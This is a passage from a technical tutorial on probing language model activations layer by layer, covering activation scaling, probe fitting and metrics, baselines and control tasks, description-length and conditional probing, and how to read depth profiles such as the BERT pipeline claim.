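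Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, measured how much a word's context changes how well its properties can be predicted from each layer. They predicted 58 properties, such as concreteness and emotional tone, from the activations of ten models. Each word appeared alone, in the question "What is the meaning of the word …?", or in 50 natural sentences whose activations they averaged. Prediction scores were lower and peaked at later layers when words appeared alone. In context, the curves were flatter and stayed at 80–90% of their peak through much of the network. The choice of method changed the results about as much as the choice of model, so two papers may disagree about the layer where a property peaks only because they used different prompts.

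### Scaling the numbers

Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the stream's vectors get longer unless the additions cancel what is already there. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (2023) measured growth of about 4.5% per layer in GPT-2 XL between layers 5 and 41, which compounds to almost a factor of five. In some other models, the vectors got shorter over some stretches of layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) also found rapid growth in Llama 3.1 70B.

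This growth has little effect on the model itself. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that each layer rescales its input before using it, so the direction of the vector matters far more than its length. A researcher's measurements may not be rescaled in this way. If all activations become five times larger, the distance between the average "formal" text and the average "informal" text also becomes five times larger, though the two groups overlap as much as before. The growth also affects linear probes, through their penalty on large weights. A ridge probe minimises its squared error plus λ‖w‖², where w is its vector of weights. With activations five times larger, weights a fifth of the size give the same predictions with 1/25 of the penalty, so a fixed λ constrains the probe less in late layers than in early ones.

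A few dimensions of an activation vector can be much larger than the others. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied this in GPT-2, BERT and two similar models. In the final layer of one of them, XLNet, one dimension averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way. It multiplies them dimension by dimension, adds up the products and divides by the vectors' lengths. The large dimension contributes 180² = 32,400 to that sum, and the other 767 add only about 460 to each vector's squared length, so two unrelated words have a similarity of about 0.99. These large dimensions tracked position and punctuation, and were not the ones that mattered most to the models' predictions. Earlier work had concluded that late layers represent word meaning poorly, but most of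 the apparent decline in those layers disappeared when Timkey and van Schijndel standardised the dimensions.

Newer models vary widely in this respect. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the largest dimension accounted for about 9% of the total variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models. Li and Subramani report activations of up to about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) found that one dimension in Gemma 3 models made the directions for negation in different languages look much more alike, and set that dimension to zero before comparing the directions.

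Standardising treats each dimension separately. For dimension i at a given layer,

zᵢ = (hᵢ − mean of hᵢ) / (standard deviation of hᵢ),

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the training texts only. Every dimension then has the same spread, including dimensions that hold mostly noise. Per-sample normalisation instead divides each text's vector by its own length, and a large dimension can distort the result. Take two texts with activations (100, 1) and (50, 1). They differ in the first dimension and agree in the second. After division by length they are roughly (1, 0.01) and (1, 0.02), so they now agree in the first and differ twofold in the second.

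The scaling of activations can change the order in which properties appear to emerge across layers. In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models* (ICML 2026), Bouwens trained 128 probes on four models to find where 16 categories of task, such as logical reasoning and spatial navigation, become decodable. The default pipeline standardised each dimension. Its ranking of the categories had a correlation of only 0.287 with the ranking from raw activations, and 0.101 with the ranking from per-sample normalisation. With 16 categories, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, though the first is also compatible with a true correlation of 0.6. The study had only 215 prompts, about 13 per category, and could reliably detect agreement between models only if the correlation was around 0.65 or higher. Bouwens therefore reports broad early, middle and late phases instead of exact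 rankings, which is about as much as the data support.

### What makes layer numbers comparable

"Layer 8" is ambiguous even for a single model. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) counts the embedding as layer 0, so its layer 8 is the state after eight layers. Much software instead numbers the layers themselves from 0, which makes layer 8 the ninth, and the recorded state may be that layer's input or output. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) avoids the confusion by stating that its model has 28 layers and that it searched all 29 recorded states for the peak. The fraction l/L (layer number over number of layers) is a better guide for comparing models of different depths. By this measure, layer 14 of 28 corresponds to layer 16 of 32.

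The last state can be on a different scale from the earlier ones. Bollepally and colleagues found that the distance between idioms and plain sentences in Gemma peaked at layer 25 and collapsed at the final output. This collapse probably reflects a difference in scale, because the Hugging Face library returns the last state after the model's final rescaling and the earlier states before it.

Small details missing from a method's description can together have a large effect on its scores. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* reconstructed one published method in 12 ways, all consistent with its description. The versions differed in which layers were searched for the best score, whether the average included the first token and blank tokens, whether long prompts were cut off, and how the file marked line breaks. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the scores, more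 than any other single factor and far more than the choice of model.

For its layer numbers to be comparable with another's, a paper has to state:

- the site, and whether the recording comes before or after the layer and any rescaling;
- whether layer 0 is the embedding, how many layers the model has, and which of them the search for a peak covered;
- the token position or pooling method, which tokens it leaves out, and how it treats words split into several tokens;
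- the full prompt, including where the text stands in it and where long texts are cut;
- the scaling method, and which texts supplied the means and standard deviations.

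## Training a probe at each layer and checking it against controls

After recording the activations, the researcher has one table for each layer, with a row for each text and a column for each activation dimension. Standard software can fit a probe to such a table, often in seconds. Interpreting the probe's score is harder, because a probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with the layer.

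### Fitting the probe

A residual stream 4,096 numbers wide gives a linear probe 4,096 weights to set, and few collections of graded essays are that large. With 500 essays, such a probe could reproduce any 500 scores exactly, including random ones. A penalty on large weights limits this. For numerical scores the usual choice is ridge regression, which finds the weights w and constant b that minimise

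Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²,

where xᵢ is the standardised activation vector of text i and yᵢ is its score. With λ near zero, the probe fits the training essays perfectly and usually predicts new ones badly. With a huge λ, it predicts roughly the average score for every essay.

For yes-or-no labels, logistic regression turns the same weighted sum into a probability,

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·xᵢ + b)),

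and minimises

−Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²,

where yᵢ is 1 or 0. The bracket is the log of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label, so confident mistakes cost the most. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of probe to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Some software asks for C, an inverse of the penalty, so a large C means a weak penalty.

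The order of the steps matters as much as the formulas:

1. Set aside whole groups of texts (authors, books or essay questions) for the final test.
2. Divide the remaining texts into about five folds, again keeping groups whole.
3. For each layer and each candidate λ, standardise and fit on four folds, score the fifth, and rotate until every fold has served as the test.
4. Keep the λ with the best average at each layer, refit on all the training texts, and score the test groups once.

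Choosing λ or the best layer by its score on the test groups would inflate the result. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, chose both using only the training data. They trained probes to recognise ten emotions in short descriptions of situations, using averaged activations from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Layer 11 had the highest cross-validated accuracy, 65.6%, and its probe then scored 63.6% on 800 unseen descriptions. They also trained a probe with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. It still reached 60.9% with 63% of its weights at zero, so no small set of dimensions seems to be essential.

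### R², AUC and quadratic weighted kappa

For a probe that predicts numbers,

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ is the average true score. Suppose five test essays have the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Their squared distances from the average add up to 10. A probe that predicts every score one point too high has a squared error of 5 and an R² of 0.5. If it is two points too high, the error is 20 and R² is −1, worse than predicting the average every time. The correlation between predictions and scores is 1 in both cases. This can easily happen when the test essays answer a question that raters marked more harshly, so it helps to report the correlation alongside R².

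AUC measures only how well a probe ranks examples. If three good essays get probe scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three poor ones get 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the good essay scores higher in 7 of the 9 possible good-poor pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. Always guessing the more common label can raise a probe's accuracy but not its AUC.

Essay scoring mostly uses quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which compares two sets of scores on the same scale:

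QWK = 1 − Σ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ / Σ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ.

Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays that the human scored i and the probe scored j. Eᵢⱼ is the number we would expect if the two sets of scores were unrelated, which is the row total times the column total divided by the number of essays. Take 20 essays on a three-point scale:

| | Probe: 1 | Probe: 2 | Probe: 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
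| Human: 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Human: 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 6 | 8 | 6 | 20 |

Six essays are off by one point, so the top sum is 6. We would expect 2 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 10 misses of one point and 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 misses of two points by chance. Each two-point miss counts four times, so the bottom sum is 10 + 12 = 22, and QWK is 1 − 6/22 = 0.73. If four of the six misses were off by two points instead, with the same totals and the same 14 exact matches, the top sum would rise to 18 and QWK would fall to 0.18.

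A ridge probe predicts decimal scores, which the researcher has to round before computing QWK. The ridge penalty pulls predictions towards the average, so rounding can leave the top and bottom bands almost empty. QWK may then be low even though the probe ranks the essays well.

### Classifiers that use only the text

The first comparison is with a classifier that uses none of the language model's activations. Its inputs can be the text's length, its word counts (a "bag of words", which ignores order), its short runs of characters, or a vector from a separate sentence-embedding model. If this classifier matches the probe's score, that score is no evidence that the language model does more than preserve information about the words in its input.

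In the emotion study, the layer-11 probe was right 63.6% of the time and a word-count classifier was right 54.6% of the time, while guessing would be right 10% of the time. The words alone therefore account for about five sixths of the probe's accuracy above chance, which a comparison with chance alone would not show.

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, took this control further. They trained probes to detect whether a user's request to an AI agent requires outside information, whether it requires calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something, as a booking does. The three yes-or-no answers make eight classes, so a random guess gets all three right 12.5% of the time. These properties aren't stylistic, but the method would work equally well for studying style.

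The probes used the last prompt token of each request, and related requests stayed in the same split. Besides the main test, the researchers prepared 220 requests whose wording points to the wrong answer. One of them states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests a need to look up live inventory, but the answer is already in the request. For Llama 3.1 8B, the shares of requests with all three answers right were:

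| Classifier | Main test (920 requests) | Misleading cues (220 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Runs of words and characters | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embeddings (E5) | 84.1% | 37.3% |
| Probe | 94.0% | 60.5% |

On the main test, a bag-of-words classifier, which only counts words, comes within 11 points of the probe. When the requests are worded misleadingly, the gap doubles to 22 points, which is good evidence that the probe detects something word counts miss. Results for three other models were similar. But the probe's own score also fell by 34 points on the misleading requests. Either the probe also relies partly on surface cues, or these requests, which GPT-5 wrote, are harder in other ways.

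The comparison depends on how strong the text classifiers are. The two that count words and characters were trained on only 1,600 requests, whereas Llama was pretrained on a large part of the internet. The E5 model is a fairer baseline because it is also pretrained, and a better embedding model might close some of the remaining gap.

The paper's title refers to a different finding, that Llama itself classified only 68.0% of the requests entirely correctly when prompted with four examples. The probes had 1,600 labelled examples to Llama's four, and the gap in accuracy partly reflects that difference.

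The results are also much stronger evidence that the property can be decoded than of where it is located. Layer 7 was chosen for detecting the need for processing, but layer 8 tied with it on the 160 validation requests, and several nearby layers got just one fewer right.

### Input embeddings and random weights

A probe on the averaged input embeddings measures what information is available before any layer runs. In the emotion study, it reached 54.5%, almost exactly the word-count score, as expected if the average reflects only which tokens occur. The probe at layer 11 scored 9 points higher, a gap that chance is very unlikely to produce with 800 test descriptions.

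For last-token activations, the embedding at the same position is too weak a baseline. It contains only the final token, so even a layer that only gathered the words of the text together would beat it, and the result would be mistaken for a finding. The average of the embeddings across the whole text is a better baseline here too.

Another comparison uses the same architecture with random weights. A random model has learned no grammar, but it assigns a different random vector to each word and its attention heads mix those vectors, so a probe can still recover much about which words occur. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. In the paper, a probe using averaged activations from a random BERT on 300 sentences from film reviews predicted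 the reviews' sentiment better than chance. The paper recommends testing findings against a randomised network as well as against chance.

How much a random model retains depends on which weights the researcher resets. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) reset all of GPT-2's weights. The accuracy of a linear probe for part of speech fell from 89.6% to 38.8%, still about three times the 12.6% that comes from always guessing the most common tag. On a test of whether two expressions refer to the same thing, accuracy fell from 81.2% to 78.3%, the same as always giving the more common answer. Training therefore added only about 3 points on this test, although 81.2% looks respectable by itself.

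Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used a different random baseline. They took ELMo, a 2018 model with a word-embedding layer and two recurrent layers, kept its trained embeddings, and placed an untrained recurrent network on top. A linear probe for part of speech still reached 96.3% accuracy, against 97.2% and 96.6% for the two trained layers. This baseline tests what the trained upper layers contribute, whereas resetting every weight tests what all of training contributed. The former is more relevant to a depth profile. A paper that mentions only "random weights" leaves unclear which baseline it used.

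### Shuffled labels and noise

Shuffling the labels among the training texts and refitting the probe checks the procedure. If the score on real test labels stays above chance, the procedure has a flaw, such as a test text that also appears in the training data with its label attached. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) ran this check on a three-way task with 13 models. Accuracy was between 0.69 and 0.91 with real labels and averaged 0.332 with shuffled ones. In the emotion study, shuffling reduced accuracy to 10.6%.

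Most careful studies pass the shuffled-label test, but passing it proves little. Shuffling breaks the labels' link to length as thoroughly as their link to quality, so a probe that only measures length also drops to chance and passes.

When texts come in groups, the control should shuffle the labels of whole groups together. If every sentence by one author has the same label, shuffling sentence by sentence destroys that pattern and makes the control too easy to beat. *Refit the Probe* (2026), which studies models that track a changing state through a sequence, shuffled the labels of whole sequences together, ten times for each layer. Ten shuffles are enough to estimate chance performance but too few for a significance test, because the smallest p-value they can give is 1/11, or about 0.09.

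*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses three controls: shuffled labels, a classifier on runs of three to five characters, and a probe on 64 random mixtures of each layer's dimensions. The third shows how much the score depends on having thousands of input dimensions. All three use the same splits, classifier and metric as the real probe, so that the scores can be meaningfully compared.

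Replacing the activations with noise is a much weaker control. Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026, *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*) labelled 5,088 tokens from the first five chapters of *Pride and Prejudice* as time, space, causality, character or other. Their probe on BERT's last layer reached 94% accuracy, against 47% for random vectors with the same spread, and they concluded that BERT encodes meaningful narrative information. But 70% of the tokens are "other", so always answering "other" would beat the noise control by 23 points.

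The noise vectors also contain no information about which word they stand for, whereas BERT's vectors do. The 25 causality tokens include only seven different words, with "for" appearing 11 times and "therefore" 6 times, and the random split put tokens from the same chapters in both the training and test sets. A probe could do well by remembering words. A lookup table that gives each word its most common training label would have tested this in a few lines of code.

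### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang built their control tasks to measure this kind of memorising. In their real task, the probe predicted each word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real ones. If "cat" drew "adverb", it was tagged as an adverb in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to identify each word and remember its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

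| Probe on ELMo's first recurrent layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gained 0.1 points on real tags and more than 21 points on random ones, so its extra capacity almost entirely helped it memorise. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes, but it didn't help here. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses the same method for part of speech in African languages.

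Comparing layers by selectivity is less straightforward, since a layer can be more selective simply because word identity is harder to read from it. ELMo's second layer had slightly lower accuracy (96.6%) than the first but higher selectivity (31.4), only because its accuracy on the control task was 6 points lower. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity, which is easier to read there.

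Li and colleagues confirmed that the control score depends on the activations as well as the probe. For a linear probe on GPT-2, the score fell from 48.8% to 35.8% after they reset the model's weights. If the score measured only the probe's capacity to memorise, it should have stayed the same.

Control tasks also suit words better than whole texts, as Belinkov notes. If each essay occurs once, the probe can't memorise anything that would help on new essays, so random labels give chance accuracy and selectivity is just accuracy minus chance. A probe that relies on essay length would therefore be highly selective, which makes high selectivity weaker evidence for essays than *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests. That survey, from November, describes control tasks as random labels assigned to inputs and takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property.

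A closer equivalent for texts is to give each essay question or author a random label, train the probe on those labels, and test it on new texts from the same questions or authors. If the probe does well, the activations contain information about which question or author a text belongs to. Any result from a split that shares questions or authors between training and test is then suspect.

### Description length

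Probes on two layers can reach the same accuracy even though the property is much easier to learn from one of them. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure this difference by counting the bits needed to send the labels, using the probe's predictions, to a receiver who has only the activations. If the probe gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits.

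In their "online" version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first t₁ labels go without help, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on everything sent so far and use it for the next block. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1),

where pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first i blocks.

Suppose 1,000 texts each have one of two possible labels, and the labels are sent in blocks of 100, 400 and 500. The first block takes 100 bits at any layer. At layer A, the probe trained on the first 100 texts gives the correct labels in the second block a typical probability of 0.9, or 0.15 bits each, and the probe trained on 500 texts does the same for the third block. The total is 100 + 61 + 76 = 237 bits. At layer B, the first probe gives them only 0.6, or 0.74 bits each, and the second gives 0.9. The total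 is 100 + 295 + 76 = 471 bits. The final probes are equally good, but layer B's total is higher because its probe needed more examples to reach 0.9.

Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and so favours probes that need few of them. On ELMo's embedding layer, a large probe was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the codes described the real tags in fewer bits (173 kilobits against 302 with the online code). The ranking of the two upper layers by accuracy changed with the random seed, while their ranking by description length did not. The first layer was more accurate with one seed, by 97.48% to 97.31%, and the second with another, by 97.48% to 97.38%.

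Description length also separates trained models from random ones more clearly than accuracy does. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, the probe on ELMo's first layer was only slightly more accurate than the probe on the same layer of a version with random upper layers (97.8% against 95.7%), but encoding the labels took 192 kilobits with the trained layer and 294 with the random one. The random model's description length was the same at both random layers.

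The two codes sometimes give conflicting results. On the test of whether expressions refer to the same thing, the random model scored better at layer 2 under the variational code, while the trained model scored better under the online code. For a small collection of essays, the online total will also depend on which essays come first, so averaging over several orders is worthwhile, with each group kept inside one block.

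### Counting only what a layer adds

Subtracting a baseline's score from a layer's score can hide what the layer contributes. For example, a layer might encode part of speech only for ambiguous words, such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. Few words are ambiguous in this way, so a probe on this layer would do worse than one on the word embeddings, and the difference would be negative.

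Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the baseline to both probes. With B for the baseline's vector and hₗ for the activation at layer l, they compute

score of a probe on [B; hₗ] − score of a probe on [B; 0],

where the brackets mean placing one vector after the other and 0 is a vector of zeros. The layer then gets credit for whatever it adds and loses nothing for information it lacks but B supplies. In RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, ordinary subtraction made part of speech appear to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available in the embeddings faded, while the part that came from context lasted much deeper. For named entities and sentiment, the correction changed nothing.

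The table compares the three groups' results on ELMo. The results in the first three rows are from news text in the Penn Treebank, and those in the last two are from OntoNotes, a more varied collection.

| Measure of part of speech | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, linear probe | 97.2% | 96.6% |
| Selectivity, linear probe | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| Online description length (shorter is better) | 96 kbit | 115 kbit |
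| Gain over embeddings, by subtraction | 0.20 bits | 0.16 bits |
| Gain over embeddings, conditional | 0.21 bits | 0.20 bits |

Layer 1 does better on most of the measures, layer 2 does better on selectivity, and conditional probing shows almost no difference. Accuracy and description length indicate where tags are easiest to read, and the last row indicates where context has resolved an ambiguous word.

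Conditional probing suits essays well because the baseline B can include any suspected confound. A researcher can put length and word counts in B and measure how much adding layer 20 improves predictions. Using the previous layer as B comes closer to measuring what layer 20 itself makes readable. With few texts, though, adding layer 20's 4,096 columns to a handful of baseline columns can cause overfitting and worsen predictions, so the two sets of columns may need separate penalties.

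### How large should the probe be?

The argument for simple probes is that a large enough probe can learn the task by itself. If it can recover the words of a sentence from the model's representations and has plenty of training data, it could learn to parse, and its accuracy would not show that the model represents syntax. A linear probe can do little more than extract information that is already linearly accessible. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were the most selective, but larger probes were more accurate at identifying which word another depends on, so some syntactic information was evidently not available linearly.

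Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the most accurate probe available. They define the goal as estimating the mutual information between a property T and the activations R,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property in bits and H(T | R) is what remains once the activations are known. A probe's expected loss on new data can never be below H(T | R), so H(T) minus that loss is a lower bound on the information. The best probe gives the tightest bound. On this view, learning the task and extracting the information are the same thing. They also object to selectivity because it penalises memorising, which is part of knowing a language.

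Under their definition, the true depth profile is flat. Processing can't add information about the text, so the total can't rise from one layer to the next. It hardly falls either, because two different sentences almost never get identical vectors. BERT's vectors for a sentence therefore contain as much information about its syntax as the sentence itself does. This holds for all token positions together. A single position, such as the last token, can still gain information when attention heads bring it from other positions.

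Pimentel and colleagues accept that this makes searching for information in the activations largely pointless, and call for a rigorous definition of how easy information is to extract. Their experiments also show that real probes fall well short of the ideal. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, a set of fixed word vectors, in 11 languages. In theory, BERT's vectors contain at least as much information about part of speech as fastText's in every language, but the estimate for BERT was higher in only five. In Turkish it was 4.2% lower than fastText's, an error that reflects limited training data.

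Hewitt and colleagues reply that probing should measure usable information, which is what a stated family of probes can extract, rather than mutual information. An encrypted document and its decrypted version contain the same information about the document's topic, but without the key only the decrypted version is useful. Choosing linear probes is then a hypothesis about the form in which the model stores the property. Usable information seems better for locating properties, since a measure that gives every layer the same score cannot show where a property is stored.

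The choice matters most when accuracy falls in later layers. Suppose a linear probe's accuracy drops from 90% at layer 20 to 75% at layer 30. Hewitt and colleagues would count this as a finding, because the property has become harder to read linearly, while Pimentel and colleagues would say the probe could have failed. A paper that claims late layers have lost a property therefore needs to try a stronger probe. If the stronger probe still reaches 90% at layer 30, the property is still present but encoded differently. Linear probes are enough to show that a property becomes linearly readable at layer 8, provided they are fitted in the same way at every layer.

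A larger probe doesn't always extract more information. When *Refit the Probe* repeated one of its analyses with a hidden layer added to the probe, the score rose from 0.961 to 0.969 in one trained transformer and fell from 0.560 to 0.525 in another. Belinkov notes that several early studies got higher scores from larger probes but the same ranking of representations. A few hundred essays probably provide only enough data to train a linear probe and a probe with about ten hidden units.

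## Reading the curve of probe scores across layers

Fitting a probe at every layer gives a depth profile, the curve of scores from the embedding to the last layer. Papers often reduce this curve to one number, as in "style peaks at layer 22". Depending on which number is chosen, the same property can appear to be at the top of a model or near the bottom.

### Three summaries of the same curve

Suppose a model has four layers, and its probes score 0.60 on the embedding (layer 0) and then 0.80, 0.88, 0.90 and 0.90.

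The simplest summary is the peak layer, the one with the highest score. Layers 3 and 4 tie here, so the curve first reaches its peak at layer 3. Another summary is the first layer whose score is within a chosen margin of the peak. That is layer 3 with a margin of 0.01, layer 2 with 0.02, and layer 1 with 0.10. Because the result depends on the margin, researchers should fix it before they see the curve.

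A third summary averages the layer numbers, weighting each by how much that layer improves on the one before. With Sₗ for the score at layer l,

average layer = Σ l(Sₗ − Sₗ₋₁) / Σ (Sₗ − Sₗ₋₁).

| Layer | Score | Gain | Layer × gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | | |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Total | | 0.30 | 0.42 |

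The average layer is 0.42/0.30 = 1.4. Two thirds of the improvement comes at layer 1, but the peak layer depends entirely on the last 0.02 of improvement. From the same scores, a paper that reports the peak could therefore place the property three quarters of the way up the model, while one that reports the average could place it about a third of the way up.

The average can also mislead, because a lower score at a single layer can shift it a lot. If the score at layer 4 fell to 0.84, the average would drop from 1.4 to 0.75, even if the scores at layers 0 to 3 stayed the same. Tenney and colleagues, who used this kind of average on BERT, largely avoided this problem with cumulative scoring. Their probe for layer l receives all layers from 0 to l, so its score rarely falls when a layer is added.

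Real curves can be just as ambiguous. *AdaptiveK* (2025) trained probes to predict a text's complexity from the activations of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. The correlation between predicted and true complexity was 0.766 at layer 4, 0.814 at layer 22 and 0.801 at layer 24. The paper concludes that deeper layers capture complexity progressively better, but layer 4 reaches 94% of the peak correlation. Choosing the earliest of these layers within 0.05 of the peak, instead of the peak itself, would change the property's estimated location from layer 22 to layer 4. The gain-weighted average would also need a score for layer 0, to show how much a probe can predict before any layer has run.

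### Flat curves and late falls

If every layer scores about 0.90, the curve doesn't tie the property to any particular layer, since the residual stream may be carrying it from layer to layer. The curve will still have a peak, because scores vary by chance.

Suppose the probes at layers 14 and 20 are tested on the same 400 texts, and layer 20 scores 1.5 points higher. Only the layer 20 probe is right on 18 texts, and only the layer 14 probe is right on 12. Thirty coin tosses usually give between 10 and 20 heads, so an 18–12 split is no evidence that layer 20 is better. Picking the best of 30 layers makes a chance lead like this more likely.

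Huang and colleagues corrected the significance of each model's peak for the number of layers they had searched. This guards against mistaking a chance score for a real one, but it doesn't show that the peak layer scores higher than its neighbours. To test that, a researcher can resample the test texts with replacement many times and record the peak layer each time. If the peaks range from layer 9 to layer 27, that range is the result to report.

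The gain-weighted average is meaningless on a flat curve because it divides by the total gain, which is close to zero. For example, scores of 0.90, 0.93, 0.91, 0.91 and 0.91 give an average layer of −1.

Probe accuracy can fall in the last layers even if the model has not deleted the information. Suppose formal and informal texts differ by 2 units along some direction at layer 20, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The best cut-off then classifies 84% of texts correctly. If layers 21 to 30 add something unrelated to formality along the same direction, also with a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation within each group grows to √2, or about 1.41. Accuracy falls to 76%, although the 2-unit difference remains. If the unrelated quantity can also be read from some other direction, a probe with enough training texts could learn to subtract it and get back to 84%. With few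 texts, a late fall may only mean that the probe has more to subtract and too little data to learn how.

### The BERT pipeline as a test case

The best-known claim from summaries like these is that BERT works in the same order as older language software, which ran separate programs one after another. The first program tagged parts of speech, the next parsed the sentence, and later ones found names, worked out who did what to whom (semantic roles) and matched pronouns to what they refer to (coreference). Tenney and colleagues found that the regions responsible for these steps appear in the same order across BERT's layers.

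Besides the average from cumulative scores, "BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" uses a probe that takes a weighted sum of all the layers. The probe learns one weight sₗ for each layer l, and the weights add up to 1. The paper's "centre of gravity", Σ l·sₗ, is high when the probe draws mostly on late layers. Its claim is looser than "pipeline" suggests, since it also reports that BERT often revised a lower-level decision after higher-level information had resolved an ambiguity.

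*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020), which compared a Dutch BERT with a multilingual one, points out that a probe's learned layer weights fit only the training data, so they don't show which layers matter on unseen texts. The weights still formed mostly smooth curves when plotted by depth, even though the probe had no information about the order of the layers. The paper takes this as evidence that the models add and remove useful information gradually. Gradual change also makes neighbouring layers similar, so a probe could presumably shift weight from one to the next with little effect on its predictions.

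An average can also hide differences between examples. If a model resolves easy pronouns at layer 2 and hard ones at layer 10, the gain-weighted average for coreference is layer 6 in a collection where half the pronouns are easy, and layer 3.6 in one where 80% are easy. The model resolves no pronouns at either depth, and the averages differ only because the collections contain different shares of easy pronouns. Niu, Lu and Penn re-examined the evidence for the pipeline in 2022 and, in Li and Subramani's summary, argued that the pattern is more nuanced than depth alone explains.

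In the same year, Li and colleagues questioned the reliability of probes. They tuned a prefix of artificial tokens so that GPT-2 would answer the test questions directly. This method was 94.3% accurate on parts of speech, compared with 89.6% for a linear probe on the last layer. On phrase types, such as noun phrase or verb phrase, the figures were 86.7% and 71.3%. The model's own answers also come from the last layer, so that layer evidently supports much better phrase labelling than the linear probe suggests. Comparing the two properties by linear probe alone would therefore exaggerate how much more phrase types had faded.

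The prefix complicates the comparison because it changes how the model processes the sentence. The prefix also learns, reaching 74.5% on random tags, against 48.8% for the linear probe. Li and colleagues therefore looked for where GPT-2 stores each property by removing attention heads and keeping the subset that the task needed most. This measures which components a task depends on rather than which layers a probe can read.

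The order that Tenney and colleagues found is best read as an order of averages over particular texts. A model could show this order even if it tags, parses and resolves pronouns in overlapping layers.

### Word identity and grammar in newer models

Li and Subramani (ACL 2026) repeated this sort of analysis on 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, in six languages. They fed each model whole sentences and probed the residual stream at the last token of a target word. They trained one probe to predict the word's inflection and another to predict its base form.

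The curve for inflection was almost flat. Accuracy in English stayed between about 0.9 and 1.0 at every depth. It exceeded 0.9 at most depths in Chinese, German, French and Russian, and was between 0.8 and 0.9 in Turkish. Accuracy was also 0.4 to 0.6 higher than on random labels, so memorising words can't explain the result. But the "-ed" of "walked" is part of the input, so a model that only preserved its input would also give a flat curve. Ambiguous forms, like "walk" as an infinitive or a present tense, would better test what the layers contribute, but Li and Subramani note that they did not examine these separately.

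Accuracy in predicting a word's base form started between 0.8 and 1.0 in English and fell with depth, most steeply in encoders such as BERT and least in the large GPT-type models. The steepest fall was in Turkish, from 0.95 to 0.25. Accuracy on random labels was about as high as on real ones throughout, which Li and Subramani take as a sign that the early scores mostly reflect surface correlations. But the control gives each word form a fixed random label, and a word form nearly always has a fixed base form too, so both tasks amount to looking up a label for a word. Selectivity, the gap between the two accuracies, would therefore be near zero even if the model stored word identity perfectly.

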